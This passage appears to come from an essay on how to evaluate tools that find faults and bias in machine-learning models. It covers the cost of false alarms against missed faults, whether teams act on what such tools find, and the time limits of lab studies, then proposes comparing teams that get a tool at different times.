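The two extra faults found with the tool came with 18 extra false alarms, each of which might take an engineer a day to investigate. The tool is therefore worth using only if missing a fault is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true for a medical model but not for one that recommends songs. Researchers who counted only the faults would call the tool a success without weighing the false alarms. Kaur and colleagues' study can't be used to count false alarms, because all of its data sets had faults.

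Finding a fault also achieves little if nobody acts on it. Berman and colleagues note that practitioners may find it easy to test a model for fairness in a study but struggle to act on the results with their team at work. Researchers should therefore record whether the team fixed the model, delayed its release or abandoned it, and whether any fixed version performed better on fresh data. Of the three What-If Tool cases, only the first includes a fix, and Wexler and colleagues don't report how much it improved the model.

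All this is hard to measure in a lab study because a proper inspection takes a long time. In a pilot for *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias* (2020), some people took more than two hours to check one model when they were free to examine any demographic group. The researchers restricted the groups to keep the main sessions to 60 to 75 minutes. This was a reasonable compromise, but it removed much of the work of deciding where to look, which an exploratory tool is supposed to help with. A company could instead give the tool to some teams a few months before others, then compare how many faults each team catches before release and how many its customers find afterwards.
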